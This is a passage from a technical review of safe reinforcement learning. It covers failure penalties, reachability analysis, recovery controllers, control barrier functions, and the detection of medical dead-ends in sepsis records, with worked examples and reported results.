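No penalty ensures that the agent chooses the permitted probability of 0.1. At a penalty of exactly 10, the policy with that probability is among the best, but so is the policy that always fails. This calculation assumes that the agent chooses only once. If an agent that stayed put could choose again at every step, the permitted probability would fall to about 0.09, and still no penalty would make it the only best choice.

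Thomas and colleagues have the same trouble when they sketch an extension to random systems. They forbid an action if, however well the agent acts later, the risk of failure is at least some limit ω. They assume that failure then comes within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition for the penalty C has q·γ^H − ω in the denominator. They note that q cannot exceed ω, so the denominator is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive C satisfies the inequality they started from. A permitted action can carry a risk just below ω, so raising the penalty lowers its value about as much as it lowers the value of a forbidden action. They left experiments with random systems to later work.

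If noise makes failure possible from every state, a kernel that includes only states from which safety can be guaranteed is empty, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the agent perform worse. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a weaker kernel, the states from which some policy stays safe for T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An agent outside this kernel may still avoid failure. For example, if δ = 0.05, the kernel excludes a state from which the best policy has a 90% chance of staying safe for T steps.

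### What a large penalty does to learning

The theorem applies to an agent that has finished learning and knows every value exactly, but a large penalty can harm an agent that is still learning. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer falls but slower progress in walking. Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest sufficient penalty, because a very large one may cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

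A table stores the value of each state separately, so a huge negative value outside the viability kernel does not change the values inside it. A neural network, however, that learns a huge negative value for a toppling robot may also lower its estimate for a robot that is leaning but can still recover. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty makes an agent that uses a neural network both safe and optimal.

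How large the penalty must be also depends on its shape. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties for exceeding a harm budget, such as the square of the excess, generally have to be infinitely large to give exactly the right policy. If each unit of excess brings a reward of g and the penalty for a total excess of x is ρ·x², the agent does best with an excess of g/(2ρ), which is above zero for every finite ρ. If the penalty is ρ·x instead, the agent stops exceeding the budget once ρ is greater than g. The paper adds that large penalties can make the learning signal noisier and the agent too cautious.

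Penalties have worked better in practice than these objections suggest. Massiani and colleagues point to a 2019 benchmark in which agents trained with penalties learned useful policies that met the safety constraints, and outperformed some algorithms designed for constraints. But this result concerns the policies after training. During training, an agent without a model still has to fail before it learns that failure carries a large penalty.

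### How long can a fall take?

The formulas need the time to failure, which the designer usually doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues treat it as a setting, the horizon. A longer horizon is more likely to include the fall, but the agent feeds the model's predictions back into the model more often, so errors build up. *RECREG* (2026) makes a similar assumption and suggests either using prior knowledge or raising the horizon until the agent is safe enough. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot would have to fail before anyone learned that the horizon was too short.

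The horizon H* may be very long in random systems. *RECREG* assumes that if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at or above a limit, then the probability of reaching one within H* steps is too. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. It is certain to fail eventually, but the probability that it has failed takes about 10,000 steps to reach 0.01.

Some models of walking have no upper limit on how long an unavoidable fall can take. Engineers often model a walking robot as an inverted pendulum. If the robot is past the point of no return by a small distance d, the distance grows as d·e^t, with time t in suitable units. It takes 6.9 units to grow from 0.001 to 1 and 13.8 units to grow from 0.000001 to 1, and the time increases without limit as the starting distance gets smaller. No fixed H* therefore covers every state from which the robot is certain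 to fall.

Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are good for control but wrong about this borderline. They cite calculations for similar walking models in which any walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. They also cite a model that describes honeybee landings well but implies that the bee never quite touches down, because its speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance. Real bees land because they stretch out their legs. Their argument makes a time limit plausible for falls, but not for every kind of harm. Fraichard showed that with moving obstacles, a collision that is already certain can be arbitrarily far in the future.

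### Agents that stay partly random

Many current methods reward the agent for keeping its choices varied. They add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature, to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and about 1.39 if it chooses evenly among four actions. Thomas and colleagues built on one of these methods.

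In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues extend the theory of penalties to these agents. The best policy now takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), as in Boltzmann exploration. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty rules out an unsafe action, but a large enough penalty can push the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen limit. Above a certain finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is also always safe, so engineers can train the random policy and then run only its most likely actions.

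The penalty has to grow with the temperature, α. For an unsafe action to be a million times less likely than a safe one, its value must be lower by 13.8·α. If the failure is 50 steps away and γ is 0.95, lowering the value by 1 requires a penalty of about 13. The difference in value alone therefore requires a penalty of about 180 at a temperature of 1 and about 900 at a temperature of 5. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the agent unsafe again.

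In return, the randomness can keep the agent away from danger. Next to a cliff, one of four moves is fatal. An agent that avoids it has three left, which lowers its maximum entropy from 1.39 to 1.10, so it prefers to walk further from the edge. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues tested whether this protects robots against disturbances. They trained a pendulum with a penalty of 90 and a hopper with a penalty of 500 (the paper's settings table lists 300). They then had the trained agents take only their most likely actions, with random noise added. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

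| Temperature in training | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 89% | 83% |

Higher temperatures made both robots much harder to destabilize, though the hopper's results varied widely between training runs. At the lowest and highest temperatures, the hopper also failed in some episodes even without noise, so a penalty hundreds of times larger than the usual reward for a step did not make the trained policy reliably safe. Some hoppers trained at high temperatures satisfied the safety condition without doing the task. They avoided falling by standing still, since this simulation kept the bonus for staying upright.

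### Planning with the average future

A penalty can influence a plan only if the agent's model predicts the failure. Many models that learn from video or sensor data predict a single future for each plan, and training makes that prediction the average of the possible futures. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) prove in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* that a planner using such a model cannot properly handle irreversible accidents.

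In one example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing ice or in 20 by walking around it. The ice breaks half the time, leaving the agent stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average. Averaging the outcomes themselves, "across" and "fallen in", gives a point between them, which does not show a fall.

The proof compares this world with a harmless world where stepping onto the ice always leads to exactly that point in between and then to the goal.

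| World | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| The ice always holds | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| The ice breaks half the time | 30 steps on average | 20 steps |

A planner given only the averages has the same information in both worlds, so it crosses with the same probability, q, in both. On average it wastes 10·(1 − q) steps where the ice holds and 10·q where it breaks, which adds up to 10 for any q. To avoid the fall, it must also take the detour where the ice holds. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the prediction doesn't include a fall.

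The planner on the ice made its error by averaging the possible futures before scoring them, and the Mars planner that used the average terrain made the same kind of mistake. If a planner scores each future separately and then averages the scores, each future with a fall gets the full penalty. Thomas and colleagues do this, so their penalty still counts when only some of the networks predict a fall.

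Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner that samples eight futures for each plan and scores each future by the time the agent takes to reach the goal. The planner counts a fall as using up the rest of the episode, even if the agent lies close to the goal. In a simulation of the ice, a planner with one predicted future succeeded in 77.5 per cent of episodes, while every planner that considered several futures succeeded in at least 96.5 per cent. Across four tasks with hazards, the full method succeeded in 91.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 70.1 per cent when it used a single predicted future and 63.4 per cent when it scored futures by their distance from the goal. Searching through at least 20 times as many plans raised the single-future planner's success on the ice to 87.5 per cent but barely changed its results on the other tasks tested.

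The method did badly at moving objects. When the task was to push a block around a pit, it succeeded in 13.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 37.5 per cent for the original planner, which pushed the block straight across. The method planned too few steps ahead to complete the safe route.

This planner learns which outcomes are irreversible without having them labelled. It identifies a state as a trap when no recorded episode leads out of it. The recordings therefore have to include accidents. In the data for one task, a robot arm broke in 21.6 per cent of the episodes.

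## Robots with a recovery controller: what can still be saved

Harm counts as unavoidable only if every possible policy, even the best one, would lead to it. But a robot in training has only the policy it is still learning and sometimes a recovery controller, a separate program that engineers have built or trained to bring the robot back from danger. Whether the robot can still avoid harm therefore depends on which policy chooses its actions from then on.

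### One car, three drivers

In the first example, a car that holds its speed at 40 metres from the wall is 25 metres away a second later, still travelling at 15 metres per second. What happens next depends on who drives:

| Policy from here on | Result |
|---|---|
| The best policy brakes every second | The car stops 2.5 metres before the wall |
| A gentle recovery controller brakes every other second, to spare the passengers | The car hits the wall in the third second |
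| A beginner chooses among the three actions at random | The car crashes unless the beginner brakes three times in a row, so the risk is at least 96 per cent |

By the turbine paper's definitions, this state is not supercritical, because one policy is certain to avoid the crash. But holding speed at 40 metres was already a mistake if the car can rely only on the gentle controller or the beginner.

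Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the states that are safe under a given policy from the largest safe set, which contains every state that is safe under at least one policy. An agent that judges states by its own poor policy will therefore avoid some it could have explored. It can explore more if it judges them by the best policy, but then it needs a policy nearly that good when it gets into trouble.

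### The smallest margin on the best path

Control theorists have a method for computing the largest safe set, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The designer supplies a margin function g, which is negative in failure states and positive in states that are clearly allowed. For the car, g can be the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the smallest margin on the best possible future path:

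V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ]

If V is below zero, every policy leads to failure at some point. If it is zero or more, some policy avoids failure for ever, so the state belongs to the viability kernel. The table also gives the smallest margin under the gentle controller. (To get negative numbers, the calculation lets the car drive on through the wall and counts the metres beyond it as negative.)

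| State of the car | Margin now | Smallest margin, best policy | Smallest margin, gentle controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m away at 15 m/s | 40 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 m away at 15 m/s | 25 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| 22.5 m away at 20 m/s | 22.5 | −17.5 | −47.5 |

The method can also account for disturbances such as wind. The version in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the disturbance always works against the robot, so a state counts as safe only if the robot can cope with the worst case.

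Engineers usually compute V on a grid of states, which soon becomes impractical as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 grid points, one with five has 10 billion, and one with 18 has 10³⁶. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, far fewer than a walking robot has.

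### An equation that an agent can learn from

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made it possible to learn V from experience instead. If every action has one certain result, V satisfies

V(s) = min[ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) ]

The smallest margin from here on is either the present one or the best that the agent can still achieve from the next state, whichever is lower. Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor:

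V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min[ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) ]

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends at once, and only the present margin counts. This discounted safety Bellman equation closely resembles the turbine paper's equation for the lowest reward to come:

| Part of the equation | Turbine paper, 2008 | Discounted safety equation, 2019 |
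|---|---|---|
| What the minimum is taken over | Rewards of transitions, R(s, a, s′) | Margins of states, g(s) |
| How the future enters | maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | maxₐ V(s′) |
| Actions with several possible results | The worst next state counts | Each action has one result |
| Threshold for safety | τ | 0 |
| Discounting | None | Weight 1 − γ on the present margin, γ on the minimum |

Discounting removes the false solutions. Without it, V = −1,000 in every state can satisfy both this equation and the turbine equation. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 5, the right-hand side becomes 0.5 − 900 = −899.5, so −1,000 is no longer a solution. Each pass through the equation multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most 0.9. This property, called contraction, means that there is only one solution and that the estimates approach it from any starting point. After 100 passes, an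 initial error of 1,000 is below 0.03. Hans and colleagues avoided false solutions by starting every value at plus infinity, but a neural network starts with arbitrary estimates.

Fisac and colleagues checked the safety results from Q-learning against exact and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. According to Ganai and colleagues, the largest of these systems was a jumping "half-cheetah".

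The disadvantage of discounting is that zero no longer marks the exact boundary, because the present margin now counts towards the value. The car at 22.5 metres and 20 metres per second cannot be saved. Its discounted value is −10.5 with γ = 0.9, which correctly classifies it as unsafe, but +9.5 with γ = 0.5. The threshold would classify it as safe for any γ below about 0.72. Discounting alone cannot make a safe state look unsafe, because if no margin on the best path is negative, the discounted value is not negative either.

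The remedy is to choose γ close to 1. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot safety, the solution then approaches the original value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues, however, that some discounted equations converge only because they change what the value means, and proposes one meant to leave the boundary unchanged.

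Hsu and colleagues found that the error from discounting changes direction when the robot also has to reach a target. A run that ends early then counts as a success only if the robot is already at the target, so discounting makes success harder. They prove that the set computed with discounting contains only states from which the robot can reach the target without failing on the way. A neural network may still get this set wrong, so they treat the learned policy as untrusted and have a supervisory controller check it.

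Fisac and colleagues' equation applies to systems without randomness. Ganai and colleagues explain that in a random system, such an equation gives the expected worst violation, which is of little use if the robot must never fail. If the designer replaces the margin with a signal that is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, the value becomes the lowest achievable probability of failure, like β for the feed tank.

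### A way back for the next few seconds

A robot may not need to know the whole safe set if it can find a way out of each situation as it arises. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm called SHERPA that searches for a temporary backup at each step, whereas the turbine agent needed one backup policy that worked everywhere. A temporary backup is a short series of commands that would bring the aircraft close to a state it has already visited. If SHERPA finds no backup for an action, the aircraft's agent does not take it.

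The agent has only upper and lower bounds on how the aircraft moves, so it predicts a range of possible positions. These ranges grow quickly, which is a good reason to keep backups short. If the acceleration is uncertain by 1 metre per second squared either way, the position is uncertain by half a metre after one second and by 12.5 metres after five.

The agent also receives a warning when a fatal state is nearby. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) point out that these warnings do not reveal a "lead-to-fatal" state, from which every future path ends in a fatal one. They therefore keep the agent near familiar states. This rule is sensible but does not prove safety, because a safe state can be very close to a lead-to-fatal one. At 15 metres per second, for example, the car can stop from 23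 metres away but not from 22.

In simulation, SHERPA kept a simplified quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, away from dangerous states. It was not sufficient for aircraft with more complex dynamics, so the 2018 paper adds a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA, which scores actions by safety metrics. The researchers tested it on simulated altitude control. The 2016 paper's metrics account for the warnings so far and how well the agent knows the surrounding states. By comparing scores, the agent can always choose an action, even when it can find no backup, but the best-scoring action may still be bad.

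### Handing over when the risk is too high

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two learned policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy only tries to reduce risk. Before each action, the agent estimates the risk of what the task policy proposes:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the present state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action chosen by the two policies together. If the estimate exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead.

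With γ_risk = 1, this is the probability of a violation, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's work on the feed tank. With γ_risk = 0.8, a violation certain to happen ten steps later has a risk of only 0.11, which is below a threshold of 0.3.

The agent starts with recorded examples of violations, which people may have collected under supervision or the robot may have produced during other tasks, so it can learn to recognize danger before it begins the new task. After an intervention, the agent records the action the task policy proposed, together with the result of the recovery action. Without this relabelling, the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe action, because the training data would not link its proposal to what followed.

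In six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many task successes per violation as the next best method. But its risk estimate depends on a policy that is still learning, so a state may look dangerous only because the agent cannot handle it yet.

### Judging a state by the safest policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that they are very dangerous and stops practising on them. The learner could keep practising if an expert were ready to take over in time.

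This method follows Recovery RL but estimates the risk that would remain if the recovery policy, trained to be as safe as possible, took over after the proposed action. The lowest achievable risk cannot exceed the risk under another policy, so at the same threshold the agent may do everything that a test based on that other policy allows, and possibly more. For the car 25 metres from the wall, the risk is at least 0.96 under the beginner's policy and 0 under the safest policy. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent could hold its speed at 40 metres if the test used the safest policy's risk, but not if it used the beginner's.

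Zhang and colleagues also show how to set the threshold. Like Thomas and colleagues, they assume that failure comes within H steps of entering a dead-end, a state from which every policy leads to failure. If every action has one certain result, the discounted risk in a dead-end is at least γ^(H−1), so an action that leads there has a risk of at least γ^H. An action that leads to a safe state has a risk of 0. A threshold of γ^H therefore excludes exactly the actions that lead to dead-ends. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.35 for H = 10 but only 0.005 for H = 50, where a small error in the estimated risk could make an action that leads to a dead-end appear safe.

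Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a target without entering forbidden areas. The table gives the average reward of the finished policy, with the number of violations during training in brackets.

| Robot | Learner without safety measures | Recovery RL | Risk judged by the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.6 (12,375) | 1.2 (408) | 14.1 (236) |
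| Car | 16.7 (14,850) | 1.8 (1,006) | 15.4 (786) |
| Four-legged "Doggo" | 17.0 (31,450) | 7.0 (546) | 7.0 (706) |

The point and car robots gained much from the extra freedom and had fewer violations during training. The four-legged robot gained almost nothing and had more violations. But the car's finished policy broke the rules in 9.1 per cent of test episodes, compared with 4.3 per cent with Recovery RL. Both recovery methods first learned from two million recorded steps, half from an ordinary learner's training and half from random actions. The table does not count the violations in those recordings.

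A boundary drawn for the safest policy leaves little room for mistakes. The car at 25 metres can stop only if the recovery policy brakes at once and keeps braking. A learned recovery policy will sometimes fail to do this, and Zhang and colleagues use a small threshold to allow for uncertainty.

### SafeExplorer: learning while another controller keeps intervening

A recovery controller also changes the data the agent learns from. Many robots learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. PPO assumes that the policy it is improving chose all the actions, so the updates are biased if a recovery controller chose some of them.

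*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this bias. The designer defines a safe region around the upright posture, based on the robot's height and tilt. When the robot leaves this region, a fixed recovery controller takes over until the robot returns or falls. The region grows during training, so the robot gradually has to handle more situations without the recovery controller.

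The correction follows from how likely a whole run is. That likelihood is a product of the probabilities of the learner's actions, the recovery controller's actions and the environment's responses. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the learner's terms depend on the parameters θ that training adjusts, so the others vanish when one takes the gradient:

gradient = E[ (sum of ∇ log π_θ(a | s) over steps inside the region) × return of the whole run ]

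The recovery steps still affect the return, but the learning update neither reinforces nor discourages the recovery actions themselves. The formula also works for a deterministic controller, which the usual correction for mixed data cannot handle.

SafeExplorer makes two more changes to PPO. First, it uses the outcome of each recovery to directly compute the value of the state where that recovery began. This value is γ^k times the value of the state where the robot re-enters the region if the recovery succeeds in k steps, or a discounted penalty if the robot falls. Second, the learner also imitates the recovery controller, but only when the recovery succeeded, a condition Daneshmand and colleagues call the outcome gate.

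They tested the method on three simulated robots: a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Falls, cheetah | Falls, ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
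| PPO with an adjustable penalty for falls | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

The two methods in the middle of the table use no recovery controller and try to keep the expected number of falls within a budget. They did well where balancing was easy, but on the Go1, constrained policy optimization ended with 0.96 falls per episode against a budget of 0.05. The Recovery RL results come from a version that Daneshmand and colleagues reimplemented within PPO, so they are weak evidence about the original algorithm, which learns differently.

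The ant's recovery controller was much less reliable than those of the other two robots. During SafeExplorer's training, 8.7 per cent of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. When the researchers replayed the controller from states that trained policies had driven the ant into, it succeeded 70 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the other robots. How much a recovery controller can save therefore depends on the controller and on how far off balance the robot is when the controller takes over.

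The outcome gate mattered most here. SafeExplorer reached the target reward of 2,250 for the ant in all ten runs, while versions without the gate reached it in at most two. With the recovery controller switched off after training, SafeExplorer's ant still earned 3,124 with 90 falls, while the next best version earned 1,215 with 460. The ant had learned to avoid situations from which its controller might not be able to recover. The Go1 depended more on its controller and still used it in about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training.

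These fall counts leave out the training of the recovery controllers, which also had to learn by falling:

| Robot | Reduction in falls compared with PPO | The same, counting the controller's training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The ratios for the ant imply roughly 18,000 falls before the main training began. Reusing a controller for several tasks would mean fewer of these falls per task, and an engineer who already has a good controller avoids them. A weak controller can be worse than none. On another simulated walker, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and stopped the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a controller succeeds before starting training.

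### Control barrier functions

A recovery controller may stay in charge for many steps. Control barrier functions, another tool from control theory, usually correct one action at a time. The designer chooses a function B that is zero or more in the permitted states, and a filter allows only actions for which

B(s′) ≥ (1 − α)·B(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. If B starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. When the learner proposes an action that breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with a similar one that satisfies it.

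It is hard to find a B for which a suitable action always exists, and the distance to the wall does not work. With α = 0.5, a car 25 metres away at 15 metres per second can satisfy the rule by braking, which leaves exactly half the distance. A second later, it is 12.5 metres away at 10 metres per second, and braking would leave only 5 metres when the rule requires 6.25. The filter then permits no action, although the car could still stop. If B is instead the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, it stays at 2.5 metres while the car brakes to a standstill, so braking remains permitted. This B is the same as the Hamilton-Jacobi value in the earlier table.

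Even a good B may exclude safe actions. At 40 metres, B is 17.5, and holding speed would reduce it to 2.5. The filter blocks holding speed when α = 0.5 but allows it when α = 0.9. Ganai and colleagues mention this excess caution as a reason to learn the largest safe set instead.

A designer cannot simply work out a stopping distance for a humanoid robot. According to *λ-Reachability*, computing the safety value exactly has proved intractable for systems with many variables. The paper therefore builds on a form of the discounted safety equation that evaluates one given policy. A better policy may still be able to recover from a state that this one cannot.

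### Policy priors and tests on real robots

If engineers already have a cautious policy, the agent can judge every action by what that policy could still do afterwards. This is how the method of Wendl and colleagues keeps its costs within a budget d. At step t, the agent may take its own action a if

(cost so far) + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

The agent takes its own action only if the estimated total cost stays within a budget. Otherwise it follows a cautious policy, which the paper calls a policy prior. The total is the cost so far plus Q, a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes action a and the prior acts from then on. Q includes a penalty wherever the agent's model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and there is no discounting. An action with a Q of 5 is allowed, but one with a Q of 7 is not. As the agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and the agent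 can choose more of its own actions.

The agent practises in its learned model, where a simulated run ends when the prior would have to take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn, so the agent has an incentive to find safe behaviour that earns more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a prior that is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible, so somebody has to solve part of the safety problem in advance.

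They tested the method in simulation and on real hardware, and some of the learning took place on the hardware itself. Thananjeyan and colleagues did the same with Recovery RL, using a da Vinci surgical robot research kit that had to move around obstacles using camera images. On the robot, Recovery RL was three times as efficient as the next best method at trading off violations against successes, a smaller advantage than in most of the simulated tasks.

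*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* describes an earlier experiment with a real quadrotor. The system learned how the aircraft moved and repeatedly updated its estimate of the largest safe set. It also checked its model during flight, because a safe set based on a wrong model offers no protection. The system stayed safe in situations where existing methods failed.

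## Intensive care records: patient states from which death is unavoidable

In a dead-end, every policy leads to the undesired outcome, so handing over to a recovery controller does not help. An agent has to avoid these states, but it often gets no signal when it enters one. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* how an agent can learn to avoid them in games. In 2021, Fatemi and three other researchers applied the theory to hospital records to look for the point after which no treatment could save a patient.

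### Crossing a bridge at random

Suppose a game character has to take ten steps along a narrow bridge to reach a prize. At each step it can go forward, left or right, and a step to either side sends it over the edge. A character that moves at random gets across with probability

(1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1/59,000

The fall may last many steps. The game still accepts commands during that time, but none of them makes any difference, so the agent learns almost nothing from them.

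Fatemi and colleagues call this combination of many dead-ends and distant rewards the bridge effect. In *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application for the method, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) say a problem has this effect if an agent that chooses each action with equal probability is more likely to enter a dead-end than to reach a positive reward, for any number of steps above one.

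The remedy is a condition called security. If an action has at least an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead-end, the agent may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. In general, for an exploring policy η,

if P(dead-end | s, a) ≥ 1 − λ, then η(s, a) ≤ λ

The agent cannot apply this directly because the dead-ends and the probabilities are unknown, so it learns a second value function, q, alongside the one for its task. In q, reaching an undesired final state gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0. Rewards are not discounted, so the penalty is the same however many steps pass before that state is reached. A policy is secure if its probability of choosing action a in state s never exceeds 1 + q(s, a).

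The simplest explorer of this kind is the secure random walk, which chooses actions in proportion to their caps:

η(s, a) = (1 + q(s, a)) / Σ (1 + q(s, a′))

All values start at 0, so at first the character on the bridge picks each direction a third of the time. Once enough falls have lowered q for left and right to −0.9, the character goes forward with probability 1/1.2, or 0.83, and crosses on about one attempt in six.

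The formula can break the condition when nearly every action is dangerous. If a state has only two actions and each has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead-end, the condition caps the probability of taking each one at 0.2. No policy can be secure in such a state because the two probabilities must sum to 1, and the agent takes each action with probability 0.5.

Fatemi and colleagues compared the secure random walk with standard exploration methods in two sets of experiments. One set used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which, according to Uber, ordinary algorithms usually fail to leave the first room. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri write that an agent trained with the secure random walk learns a good policy much more quickly because it wastes less time in dead-ends. The agent still has to enter dead-ends to discover them, which does no harm in a game.

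### Two value functions for one patient

Doctors cannot try out treatments on patients to see which ones are fatal, so *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used records of treatments already given. It looked for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment for each patient, which Killian told MIT News requires less data. An agent can recognise a treatment that is certain to lead to a dead-end using only the values of dead-ends, which are the same whatever the doctors do next. To find the best treatment, it would need good estimates for every alternative and for everything that might follow.

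A patient is in a medical dead-end if they will die whatever treatment the doctors choose. In BigDATAwire's *New Machine Learning Tool Flags Risky Remedies* (2021), Killian compares this to a road that leads nowhere, every foot of which is already part of the dead end. The opposite is a rescue state, from which the patient is certain to recover if the doctors choose the right treatment at each step.

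These definitions treat chance differently than the turbine paper does. A turbine state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding harm. By that standard, a patient with a 95 per cent chance of survival under the best treatment is in a supercritical state, and so is nearly everyone in intensive care. The same patient is not in a dead-end, because even a one-in-a-million chance of recovery means that a state is not a dead-end.

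To find these states, Fatemi and colleagues define two value functions, both without discounting. Q_D uses a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step. Q_R uses a reward of +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Because Q_D assumes the best choice at every later step, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that doctors could achieve after giving treatment a in state s, like the lowest achievable risk β in the feed tank. The real risk is at least that high, since doctors will not always find the best treatment.

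This minimum has three parts: the chance of immediate death, the chance of entering a dead-end, and the chance that the patient dies later despite the best care. Here is a made-up example for one treatment:

| What the treatment leads to | Probability | Lowest risk of death from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A dead-end | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| A state that doctors can still treat | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
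| Recovery | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.50 |

Q_D is −0.5 here. The rule for a secure policy is

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

so a policy may choose this treatment at most half the time. The security condition alone would allow 60 per cent, because it counts only immediate death and dead-ends. The rule is therefore stricter than it needs to be.

The rule is also odd for a hospital, because it would allow the dangerous treatment half the time even if another treatment carried no risk. That makes sense for an agent in a game, which has to keep exploring, but a doctor would give the safe treatment. Fatemi and colleagues use the values to warn doctors and leave the choice of treatment to them.

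### A threshold that must exist somewhere

Their main theorem is that Q_D equals −1 exactly when a treatment is certain to lead to death or a dead-end. Any chance of recovery, however small, raises Q_D above −1. If there are finitely many states and treatments, the lowest Q_D among the treatments that are not certain to be fatal is also above −1, so a threshold can separate them from the certainly fatal ones. This threshold does not depend on how long patients survive in a dead-end, whereas the threshold of Zhang and colleagues for robots, γ^H, shrinks as the corresponding time grows.

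The theorem does not give the threshold's value. If one treatment leaves a patient a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival, its Q_D is −0.999, and the threshold must lie between −1 and −0.999. According to the proof, the gap may be very small.

Q_R serves as a check on Q_D. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the highest achievable chance of recovery is one minus the lowest achievable chance of death, so Q_R = 1 + Q_D. Q_R would be redundant if both values were exact. But the neural networks that estimate them make different mistakes, so a warning that requires both to agree should be wrong less often.

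Fatemi and colleagues first tried this on a small grid called LifeGate. In its dead-end zone, the agent has a 70 per cent chance per step of drifting towards a "death gate", whatever it does. After slightly incomplete training, thresholds of −0.7 for Q_D and 0.7 for Q_R classified most states correctly.

### Sepsis patients in Boston

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. For every four hours of a stay, the data contain 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment pairs one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

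One set of readings does not fully describe a patient, so one neural network condensed the history of measurements and treatments into a state. Two more networks then learned Q_D and Q_R. The researchers kept a fifth of the patients for testing: 2,660 who survived and 282 who died.

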